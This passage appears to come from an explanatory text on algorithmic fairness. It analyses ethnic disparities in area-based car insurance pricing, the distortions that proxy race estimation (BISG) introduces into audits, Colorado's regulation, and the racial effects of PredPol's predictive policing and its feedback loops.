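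The clearest evidence on area alone comes from car insurance quotes that ProPublica collected in Illinois for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reanalysed the quotes, which came from 34 insurers and covered 923 ZIP codes. In the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average liability premium was $482 a year, 35.5% more than elsewhere. The whole gap came from the driver's address, because her other details stayed the same.

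Part of it may reflect real differences in claims. According to *B-Fair* (2026), ProPublica measured risk by dividing the total liability claims paid in a ZIP code between 2012 and 2014 by the number of insured vehicles. The insurance industry objected that this average is an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own risk model. The objection has some merit, because the average covers every insured driver in the ZIP code, while the quote is for one careful teacher. But this difference can also weaken the insurers' case. If an area's claims are high because many residents have poor driving records, a careful teacher who lives there should not pay extra for that.

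The insurance regulator in Washington, DC (DISB, 2024) studied real policies, using quotes, premiums and losses from 23 insurers for 2019 to 2021. The insurers had no record of race, so the regulator inferred it. According to *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), Black drivers paid 1.46 times as much as white drivers on average, a difference of $326 a year, and Hispanic drivers paid 1.20 times as much. These averages reflect everything that affects a premium, not just the area. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, notes that Black and Hispanic drivers in the study also had more minor or at-fault accidents.

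The charity Citizens Advice started the British debate by analysing what 18,000 people who sought debt help in 2021 had paid for car insurance. Insurance Times reported that people of colour paid £250 more on average than white people, regardless of gender, age and income. The charity had no data on claims, so it could not tell whether the higher prices matched higher costs.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had that data, and its study is probably the strongest so far. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. They matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of its neighbourhood in the 2021 census, using areas of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Croucher (2025) reported on the study in December 2025 in *FCA Links Car Insurance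 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*.

Average premiums rose steeply with the share of an area's residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. Most of the difference disappeared in a regression that compared policies with the same expected claims cost, which is the insurer's own forecast of what a policy will cost in claims. The regression also accounted for the driver's age, the type of policy, the insurer, and whether the area was urban or rural.

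| | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Left unexplained | As a share of the premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | 1.1% |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | 2.4% |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | 3.5% |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | 3.1% |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | 4.5% |

The difference for Luton was almost £300 before these adjustments. The remaining £28 may reflect overheads, risks missing from the forecasts, or an extra margin that insurers add where they have little data. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the insurers' full pricing algorithms.

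### The insurers' case

Insurers defend area rating by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that a price is fair if it matches the expected cost of insuring the person who pays it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025), a letter to Colorado's insurance regulator, states what this means for audits: "Unfair discrimination cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses." On this view, the $54 gap in the example isn't evidence of unfair discrimination until someone compares it with claims.

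Charging everyone the same would also cause problems. If the insurer in the example charged all its drivers $375, those in North would pay $45 more than they cost to insure. A rival could offer them $340 and still make money. As they left, the insurer would keep the drivers from South, who cost $420 each, and would have to raise its price or lose $45 on each of them. A law could prevent this by making every insurer charge the same in both districts, but then each would have a reason to avoid customers in South, for instance by advertising only in North. The subsidy would also be poorly targeted, because it would help the 200 members of group A in South, and the 200 members of group B in North would help pay for it.

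Some people in North might stop buying insurance where it is voluntary, but that argument is weaker for car insurance. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), its director of insurance, Douglas Heller, notes that the District requires all drivers to carry insurance, and calls for changes to the market. Drivers who must buy a product have a stronger claim to a say in its pricing. They also have little control over the traffic and crime around their homes. Actuarial fairness requires only that the price match the cost, regardless of who is responsible for it.

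The British insurer Direct Line gave a different defence in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, saying that two people of different ethnicities with the same postcode and identical risk profiles would pay the same price. Any pricing formula that doesn't use ethnicity meets that standard automatically, and meeting it doesn't mean that ethnic groups pay the same on average.

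### Whether prices match claims

Actuarial fairness can be tested by checking calibration, which for a price means that premiums match losses equally well in every group. The main FCA regression is not quite such a test, because it compares premiums with the insurers' forecasts rather than actual losses. If the forecasts exaggerated the risk in minority areas, the exaggeration would count as a legitimate cost in the regression.

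Barakov and colleagues therefore also looked at the claims that insurers had paid. Forecasts exceeded payments by about the same number of pounds across neighbourhoods, except in the tenth with the highest minority shares, where the excess was slightly larger. As a percentage of the forecast, the excess fell as the minority share rose. For example, an excess of £50 is 12.5% of a £400 forecast but 8.3% of a £600 one. This gives no sign that insurers systematically exaggerated the risk in minority areas.

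The data were weak, though, because the amount paid was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers could not always tell a policy without a claim from one with a missing record. They could not run the main regression on actual claims. When they left out the zeros, payments rose faster with the minority share than forecasts did, but that comparison reflects the size of claims, not how often people make them.

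Even perfect calibration by area would not show whether area is a proxy. The table gives three possible patterns of claims for the example insurer.

| What affects claims | A in North | A in South | B in North | B in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the district | $330 | $420 | $330 | $420 |
| Only the group | $300 | $300 | $450 | $450 |
| Both | $315 | $360 | $390 | $435 |

In every row, the average cost is $330 in North and $420 in South. An insurer with no record of group membership sees the same two figures each time and charges the same premiums. To distinguish the rows, someone has to check whether district still predicts claims once group membership is in the model:

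claims = a + b × (lives in South) + c × (belongs to group B)

If only the district matters, b is $90 and the area factor is sound. If only the group matters, b is zero, and district predicts claims only because it is correlated with group. If both matter, b is $45 and half of the area difference comes from the district itself.

When only the group affects risk, the area factor is purely a proxy for group. Group B as a whole still pays less than it costs to insure, an average of $402 against $450, while group A pays $348 and costs $300. Group A's members in South pay $420 for a risk of $300. The FCA study could not run this regression because it had no data on the ethnicity of individual drivers.

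### Averaging out the protected attribute

If an insurer did have that data, it could remove the proxy effect and keep the genuine one. It would first fit a model of claims that includes both district and group. To price a driver, it would then calculate what the model predicts for a member of each group in that district, and average the predictions using each group's share of all customers:

price(district) = P(A) × cost(district, A) + P(B) × cost(district, B)

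A model without the protected attribute in effect does almost the same calculation, but with the group shares in the driver's own district:

unaware price(district) = P(A | district) × cost(district, A) + P(B | district) × cost(district, B)

For a driver in South, the unaware model gives group B a weight of 80%, because 80% of the drivers there belong to it. Averaging over all customers lowers that weight to 50%, the same as in North, so the price no longer uses district as a clue to group membership. If both district and group affect claims, the prices become $352.50 in North and $397.50 in South, and the $45 difference is due to district itself. If only group affects claims, everyone pays $375, and if only district does, the prices stay the same.

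The insurer can quote this price without knowing a new customer's group. But to fit the model, it needs the groups and claims of many past customers, and most insurers have no such records. The averaged price can also differ from the cost in each district. When only the group matters, drivers in North cost $330 and pay $375, so a rival that doesn't use the method could undercut the insurer there. The method would therefore probably have to be compulsory to last.

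### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors who lack recorded race usually estimate it, as Upstart's monitor did. (The auditors of DUO's grant checks avoided this because a statistics office gave them group counts.) The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study disparities in health care. It combines the racial mix of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives, using Bayes' rule:

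P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. Suppose 55% of people with some surname are white, 40% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. The state has 4 million white, 1 million Black and 1 million Hispanic residents. The table gives the calculation for two neighbourhoods of 2,000 people.

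| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of neighbourhood 1 | 600 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Surname share × area share | 0.55 × 0.00015 | 0.40 × 0.00120 | 0.05 × 0.00020 |
| Estimated probability | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| Residents of neighbourhood 2 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Surname share × area share | 0.55 × 0.00045 | 0.40 × 0.00010 | 0.05 × 0.00010 |
| Estimated probability | 85% | 14% | 2% |

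An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group would label someone with this surname Black in the first neighbourhood and white in the second. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Both versions assume that among people of the same race, names are unrelated to where they live, which is false when relatives live near one another.

When an insurer prices by area, a customer's address affects both the premium and the audit's estimate of the customer's race. Errors in the race estimates can therefore correlate with premiums, which can make the audit overstate or understate racial disparities.

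### How the estimates distort an audit

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people report their own race when they register. It assigned each voter the average monthly premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. All the quotes were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race could affect the premium only through ZIP code, age and gender.

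BIFSG was right about 74% of the voters it labelled Black and 86% of those it labelled white. But it labelled 32% of the voters who reported being Black (140,072 of 433,825) as white.

When voters were grouped by reported race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, Xin and colleagues replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported group, then compared the groups by estimated race. The gap shrank to $1.71 because each estimated group included many voters of the other race. White voters labelled Black lowered that group's average to $2.08 above the true white average, while Black voters labelled white raised that group's average to $0.37 above it.

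The researchers prove that mislabelling always reduces the variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. That condition held only roughly here, since 82,036 white voters were labelled Black, but the gaps between white voters and Black, Hispanic and Asian voters all shrank.

With the actual premiums and estimated race, however, the gap for Black voters was $3.42, which is 29% too large. It was still too large after controls for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 instead of $1.74). This is probably because BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area. The voters it labels Black, whichever race they reported, live disproportionately in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums are higher. Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG's errors were larger in ZIP codes with an unusual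 racial mix, and were related to premiums even after accounting for that mix.

The two-district insurer shows both distortions. The true premium gap is $54. If an auditor labels everyone in North as group A and everyone in South as group B, the labels are right 80% of the time, but the gap appears to be $90. If the auditor instead infers group from names, with the same 80% accuracy but errors unrelated to address, the gap appears to be only $32. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the labels' accuracy how large the error in the gap is, or whether the gap is overstated or understated.

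Estimates can also show a gap where none exists. Suppose the insurer's customers in each district were half A and half B, although the residents were not. The true gap would be zero, but labels based on the census would still show a gap of $90. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in credit scoring by using the racial mix of mortgage applicants, as well as residents, in each ZIP code.

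Mislabelling also weakens the test of whether area is a proxy. Suppose only the group affects claims, and an auditor's labels are right for 90% of each group in both districts. The coefficient for district should be zero, but the regression gives $42, because the labels capture only part of the effect of group membership and the regression attributes the rest to district. The auditor would wrongly conclude that almost half of the area difference came from district itself.

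One improvement is to use the probabilities directly instead of turning them into labels. In the example, each driver in North has a 20% probability of belonging to group B, and each driver in South has an 80% probability. Averaging premiums with these probabilities as weights gives exactly $54. This method works here because the premium depends only on the district. If claims also depend on the group, the weighted average can be too low.

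Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, pair this estimate with the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcome and the probabilities. For claims in the example, the weighted estimate is $54 and the slope is $90 / 0.6 = $150. The true gap in claims is $54 if only the district matters, $150 if only the group matters and $102 if both do. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates under a condition about how the outcome relates to race and to the estimated probabilities. An auditor can check this condition with a small sample of people whose race is on record, which is far easier to get than race data for everyone.

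### What Colorado requires

Colorado has gone further than most US states in trying to make such tests a legal duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to use external data or algorithms in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex and several other characteristics. Discrimination counts as unfair only if the negative outcome is disproportionate and exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. Insurers can therefore still rely on much of the actuarial argument, but they must be able to support it. The law does not require them to collect anyone's race.

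In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurance, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Insurers would have estimated race with BIFSG and looked for statistically significant differences. They would have investigated further if a group's approval rate was at least 5 percentage points below that of white applicants, or if its average premium was at least 5% above the average for all policies. Under the premium rule, the result for the example car insurer would depend on the auditor's errors. Group B's true average is 7% above the overall average. It appears to be 12% above with the address labels, which would lead to further investigation, but only 4% above with the name labels, which would end the test.

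The next step in the draft was to fit a model with and without estimated race and check whether the coefficient of any external variable changed. Any change, however small, would have counted as unfair discrimination by that variable. For premiums, the draft applied this test to a model of the premium rather than of claims. This is a serious weakness because an insurer calculates the premium from its own inputs. In the example, the premium depends only on district, so adding race would leave the district coefficient at $90. District would therefore pass the test even if it were a pure proxy and only the group affected claims.

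Colorado never adopted the draft. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) warns that requiring BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate, and says it is unclear whether the regulator will prescribe a statistical test.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force since 15 October 2025, sets governance rules for life, private car and health insurance, but not home insurance. Insurers that use external data must have a board-supervised system for determining whether the data may lead to unfair discrimination by race, keep an inventory of their data and models, and report every year. The definition of external data includes "locations", but only where the data supplement or replace traditional factors. Car insurers could argue that ordinary area rating is itself a traditional factor and so is not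 covered.

The regulation also requires insurers to describe the statistical tests they have run under the regulator's testing rules, but the regulator has not yet adopted any. It first waived this requirement for life insurers' 2024 and 2025 reports. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a version of the bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026 extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in place until the regulator adopts testing rules. A car insurer in Colorado must have a system for detecting racial discrimination, but no rule yet specifies how to estimate race, how large a gap is too large, or whether to compare premiums with claims.

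## Crime forecasts built only from place, time and type of offence

PredPol, a program that US police forces bought to plan their patrols, used only the type, place and time of past crimes, with no data about people. Its output was a set of squares on a map. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed the program, and the company that released it in 2011 renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. According to The Markup, a US news site, the company said that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other forecasting systems.

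The raw crime reports were probably personal data in the legal sense, since the address of a burglary can identify the victim. But PredPol's forecasting formula used no information about suspects, victims or residents, which makes it the clearest test of the claim that a model without such information carries no fairness risk.

### From aftershocks to map squares

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a method from seismology. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary does something similar, perhaps because burglars return to places they know. The program divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the number of crimes per day in each square n at time t:

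λₙ(t) = μₙ + the sum, over earlier crimes i in the square, of θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μₙ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.020 crimes a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary yesterday raises today's estimate to about 0.029. If no other crime occurs, the estimate falls to 0.025 six days later.

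Each morning the program re-estimated these quantities from the past 365 days of crime reports, ranked the squares and printed the top 20 for each shift. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the program's squares contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on days when officers did not receive its map. The human analyst's squares contained 2.1% on days when officers did not receive the analyst's map, and random squares would have contained about 1.0%. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out.

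The background rate depends on the crime previously recorded in each square, even though the formula doesn't refer to residents. Where groups live apart, a square can be a proxy for group membership, as the district is in the lender example.

### Who lived in the targeted areas

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual predictions, which Gizmodo had found on an unsecured cloud server linked from a Los Angeles police web page. The journalists excluded foreign customers, short records and predictions for dates when the software was not in use. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

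The journalists matched each prediction to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, they then compared the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest to the jurisdiction as a whole. For each set, the table shows the number of jurisdictions where a demographic group's share of residents was higher than in the whole jurisdiction. These numbers are minimums because the journalists allowed for error in the census estimates.

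| | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

If predictions were unrelated to who lived in an area, each count would be very roughly half of 38. The 21 for Latino residents is weak evidence by itself, but the 28 for white residents is hard to explain by chance. On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction overall, and the white share was 17% lower. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median block group was about 26% Black, while the most-targeted ones were about 51% Black. Income showed a similar pattern, with households earning under $45,000 over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions.

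The pattern varied widely. Across whole jurisdictions, the median correlation between an area's number of predictions and its Black population was only 0.16. About ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, sometimes because the predictions fell on nearly uninhabited shopping-centre car parks in wealthier white neighbourhoods. Block groups are also much bigger than prediction squares, so using them may have hidden some of the disparity. In about two-thirds of 135 areas whose population had changed little since 2010, the journalists found that the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the area's median block.

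The Markup's analysis covers the predictions but not how officers responded to them, because nearly every police department refused to release those records. In the departments that released arrest data, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests.

### Plainfield

The only useful response records came from Plainfield, New Jersey, where police said they had bought the software but hardly ever used it to direct patrols. Patrols could therefore have deterred few of the predicted crimes, which made the city a good place to test accuracy. In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018, all for squares that no officer had visited during the shift, with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 1% matched the type, place and time of a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

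Those percentages understate the program's performance, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the period. Even if the program had correctly predicted every crime, with one prediction each, its success rate would have been 336 / 23,631, or 1.4%. The share of crimes it predicted, 34 of 336 or 10%, is more informative. The Markup considers this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but does not calculate how many crimes randomly chosen squares would have predicted.

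The low success rate matters for fairness because it makes unequal patrols harder to defend. A police force that sends officers to one neighbourhood far more often than another needs forecasts accurate enough to justify the difference.

### Three ways to get the same map

Asked about the disparities, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that areas received more predictions because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". That could mean more crime happens there, or that residents report a larger share of it. Patrols may also add to the records. The table shows how each of these three causes could produce the same numbers in two districts.

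| What differs | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 100 crimes, 40 reported | 200 crimes, 80 reported |
| Reporting | 200 crimes, 40 reported | 200 crimes, 80 reported |
| Patrols | 100 crimes, 40 reported, none found by patrols | 100 crimes, 40 reported, 40 more found by patrols |

Police recorded 40 incidents in North and 80 in South in every row, so a program trained on these records makes the same forecasts each time. Sending twice as many officers to South matches the difference in crime in the first row, deprives North of protection in the second, and sends officers where officers have already been in the third.

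The totals alone are not enough to tell the explanations apart. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes checking whether an area's mix of reports resembles that of similar areas, but warns that an unusual mix is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records. Distinguishing between the explanations generally requires information from outside the police, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

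### The feedback loop as an urn

The pattern in the third row can sustain itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn model from probability theory. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains one ball for each past incident, marked with its area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area marked on it, and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, the urn gains another ball for that area. The officer has no prejudice and finds crime at each area's true rate.

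If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not converge to an even split. Its long-run mix is random, and the distribution of that mix depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share will be 60% on average, so a chance imbalance in past records does not tend to fade. If it starts with one ball for each area, every possible long-run split is equally likely.

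If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends the officer only to B. A's share of the new balls is

(A's balls × 0.10) / (A's balls × 0.10 + B's balls × 0.11)

When A has half the balls, it gets 47.6% of the new ones. When it has 40%, it gets 37.7%. A's share of the new balls is always below its current share, so its share of the total keeps falling.

The shift can take a very long time when the rates are this close. The same equations imply that the number of B's balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before A's share fell from a half to a tenth. The loop is much faster when the rates differ more and the program discards old records, as PredPol did after a year. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within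 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area, although it had 56.7% of the incidents.

The runaway result depends on the assumption that incidents enter the data only when a patrol finds them. Ensign and colleagues also derive a formula for an urn that gains balls from residents' reports, whether or not an officer is there. Applying the formula to the 10% and 11% example gives these long-run figures.

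| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Patrols sent to area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (A's true share of crime) |

With equal weights, the distortion is only about one percentage point, but it is larger when crime rates differ more. In the Oakland example, equal weights would send 59.9% of patrols to the first area instead of 56.7%. The table also assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

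The effect of this loop therefore depends on the offence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80% of reported crimes, and police at the scene for about 6%. A burglary usually enters the records because the victim reports it. Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so its records depend far more on where officers look.

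Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction. If patrols go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the force should discard 90% of the incidents that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The remaining incidents reflect the true ratio between the areas. The force keeps all incidents that residents report. But it has to know which incidents patrols found, and the crime reports that The Markup obtained from Plainfield did not record this.

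### Drug offences in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that started the debate, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on Oakland's police records of drug crime, the kind of offence for which the feedback loop should be strongest. They noted which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011 and compared these with an estimate of where drug users lived. They built the estimate from a national health survey and a simulated population with Oakland's demographics.

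Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly the same in all three groups. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in the flagged squares and fed these extra incidents back into the formula. The formula then predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the squares it was already flagging.

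PredPol reasonably replied that its software was not meant for drug crime. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald said that drug laws "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company also said it did not use arrests. Excluding drug crimes and arrests removes most of what causes the feedback in the urn model.

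Lum's employer, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, answered the critics in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data were crime reports, including some that had not led to an arrest. The two statisticians chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison, but they think their argument applies generally because any police data will be uneven. The comparison by residence is weaker because people do not always use drugs at home, but about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors.

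The Oakland study is strong evidence about what the formula does with skewed records. It can't show how skewed burglary records are, and the 20% in the second simulation is an assumption. The company only advised customers not to forecast drug crime, and The Markup found that some did, including Piscataway, New Jersey, where the software made nearly 9,600 such predictions. MacDonald replied that police agencies make their own decisions about how to use the software.

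### When victims do not call the police

Removing drug offences and arrests from the data doesn't correct for differences in how often victims report crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this problem with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. In a survey of about 10,000 people there, the share of residents who had been victims of crime in half a year ranged from 5% to 18% across 19 districts, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

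The researchers simulated six years of crimes, both reported and unreported, to match the survey. They trained one aftershock model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, then used each to predict which 50 of the city's one-kilometre squares would have the most crime each day. The simulation included no patrols, so no feedback loop could affect the results.

The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting. The model trained on reports predicted only a fifth as many hot spots there as actually existed. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, it predicted 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A much simpler model, which averaged recent crime counts, gave similar results, so the aftershock formula did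 not cause these disparities.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots close to the true number in most districts, but often put them in the wrong squares. This correction scales every square in a district by the same factor, so it does not account for where in the district the unreported crimes happened.

These results don't show which groups lose out in an American city. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to report crime, which suggests that people who distrust the police may report less. But Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which assaults between Black people were reported more often than those of any other racial combination (44% against 25–33%). Unequal reporting could therefore add to the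 number of predictions in Black neighbourhoods in some American cities and leave such neighbourhoods with too little protection in others.

### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's developers could cite *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed arrests from a randomised trial of the program in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map from either the program or a human analyst, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The program used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

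Across the three divisions, the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and program days (p = 0.70). It also did not differ significantly inside the predicted squares (p = 0.40), although arrests there roughly doubled on program days. The table lists analyst days first and program days second.

| Division | Arrests in the squares | Recorded crimes in the squares | Arrests per 100 crimes |
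|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 221 → 714 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 → 57 | 485 → 1,021 | 7.0 → 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 993 → 1,937 | 10.3 → 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues argue that the extra arrests are understandable because the program picked squares with more crime, and that arrests per crime did not rise. That is reasonable if patrols do not affect the number of recorded crimes, but the count covered all types of crime, including those that officers discover themselves. If a patrol finds someone with drugs, it adds one arrest and one crime to the counts, so the ratio can stay level even while patrols are adding to recorded crime.

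The ethnic comparison is a sound test of whether using the program's map instead of an analyst's changed who was arrested, but it does not show that either map was fair. If both maps sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino areas, the trial would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues state that their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased.

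The number of arrests inside the squares is also small. In Southwest, Black people made up 71 of 102 arrests on analyst days and 158 of 208 on program days, a rise from 70% to 76%. If the arrests are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a change between a fall of about 4 percentage points and a rise of about 17. The division-wide counts are larger, but only about 8% of Southwest's arrests on program days took place in the squares, so a change there would barely affect the division-wide figures.

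The trial was not designed to detect a feedback loop either. The program learned from crime reports made on both kinds of day, so any loop would have affected its later forecasts without appearing as a difference between the two conditions.

Arrest counts also leave out most of what patrols do. Akpinar and colleagues mention a field experiment in Pittsburgh with 20,000 hot-spot patrols and four arrests. The number of arrests would hardly show whether residents welcomed or resented those patrols.

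### A metric for places

A map square has no race, so an auditor has to decide how to get from places to people. The most direct way is to calculate each group's average exposure:

exposure of a group = the sum, over all areas, of the share of the group living there × the number of predictions there

Suppose a month's forecasts put 30 predictions in North and 90 in South. As in the lender example, 80% of group A live in North and 80% of group B in South. The average member of A lives in a district with 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 predictions, and the average member of B in one with 78, or 1.9 times as many. Comparing these averages applies demographic parity to places. The Markup reports that in 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders made this kind of comparison for Indianapolis. The team found that the software would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol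 as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. It also found a way to shrink the gap, which made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

Testing that reply requires a second measure that takes crime into account. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, divide each neighbourhood's share of the police by its share of the crime. In the example, both districts score 1 if South has three times as much crime as North. But a program that prints only the top 20 squares could put all 120 predictions in South. The ratio would then be 1.33 in South and zero in North, and group B's exposure would be four times group A's. The ratio can therefore reveal a disparity caused by the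 cut-off rather than by crime.

This audit works only if the crime figures are right. An auditor who uses police records will get a reassuring result in all three rows of the earlier table, just as the lender's scores looked calibrated when checked against its own faulty records. Outside a simulation, the same weakness affects Akpinar and colleagues' measure, which is how much actual crime a square needs before the program selects it.

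Exposure is probably the best measure to start with, because it requires only a map and a census. It is also close to a false positive rate, because nearly everyone in a flagged square has nothing to do with the predicted crime, so a group's average exposure nearly equals that of its innocent members. The police-to-crime ratio, preferably with crime figures from a victim survey, can then help judge whether a difference in exposure between groups is justified. The false discovery rate is less useful because, as with the lender, it can be the same for groups with very different exposure.

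Semsar and colleagues used these measures to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps in a simulation of Baltimore. Over 300 simulated days and eight scenarios, PredPol's method had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police share in five scenarios, and in the police-to-crime ratio in six. It also tended to amplify bias faster, so a longer run might have reversed the ranking. In some scenarios, the over-policed neighbourhoods were the white ones. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all crime and gives each the same 40% chance of being reported, so it leaves out unequal reporting. Still, the results suggest that going back to hand-drawn hot spots would not be enough to remove the disparity.

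### Forecasting by place in 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar SoundThinking product, but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction model's source code. Of the 13 police forces that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had already stopped using the software, and one police chief called it "a useless tool". The evidence that such programs reduce crime is mixed. Mohler and colleagues reported an average 7.4% drop in crime with patrols based on their forecasts, whereas the R Street Institute notes that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime.

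The method is still in use although the company no longer operates, and Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities simulate any such system on local data before using it. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts for map squares, because they make no prediction about a particular person.

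## A health risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex medical needs. Patients who join get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial risk scores to find the patients who would benefit most. Hospitals and insurers apply these scores to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

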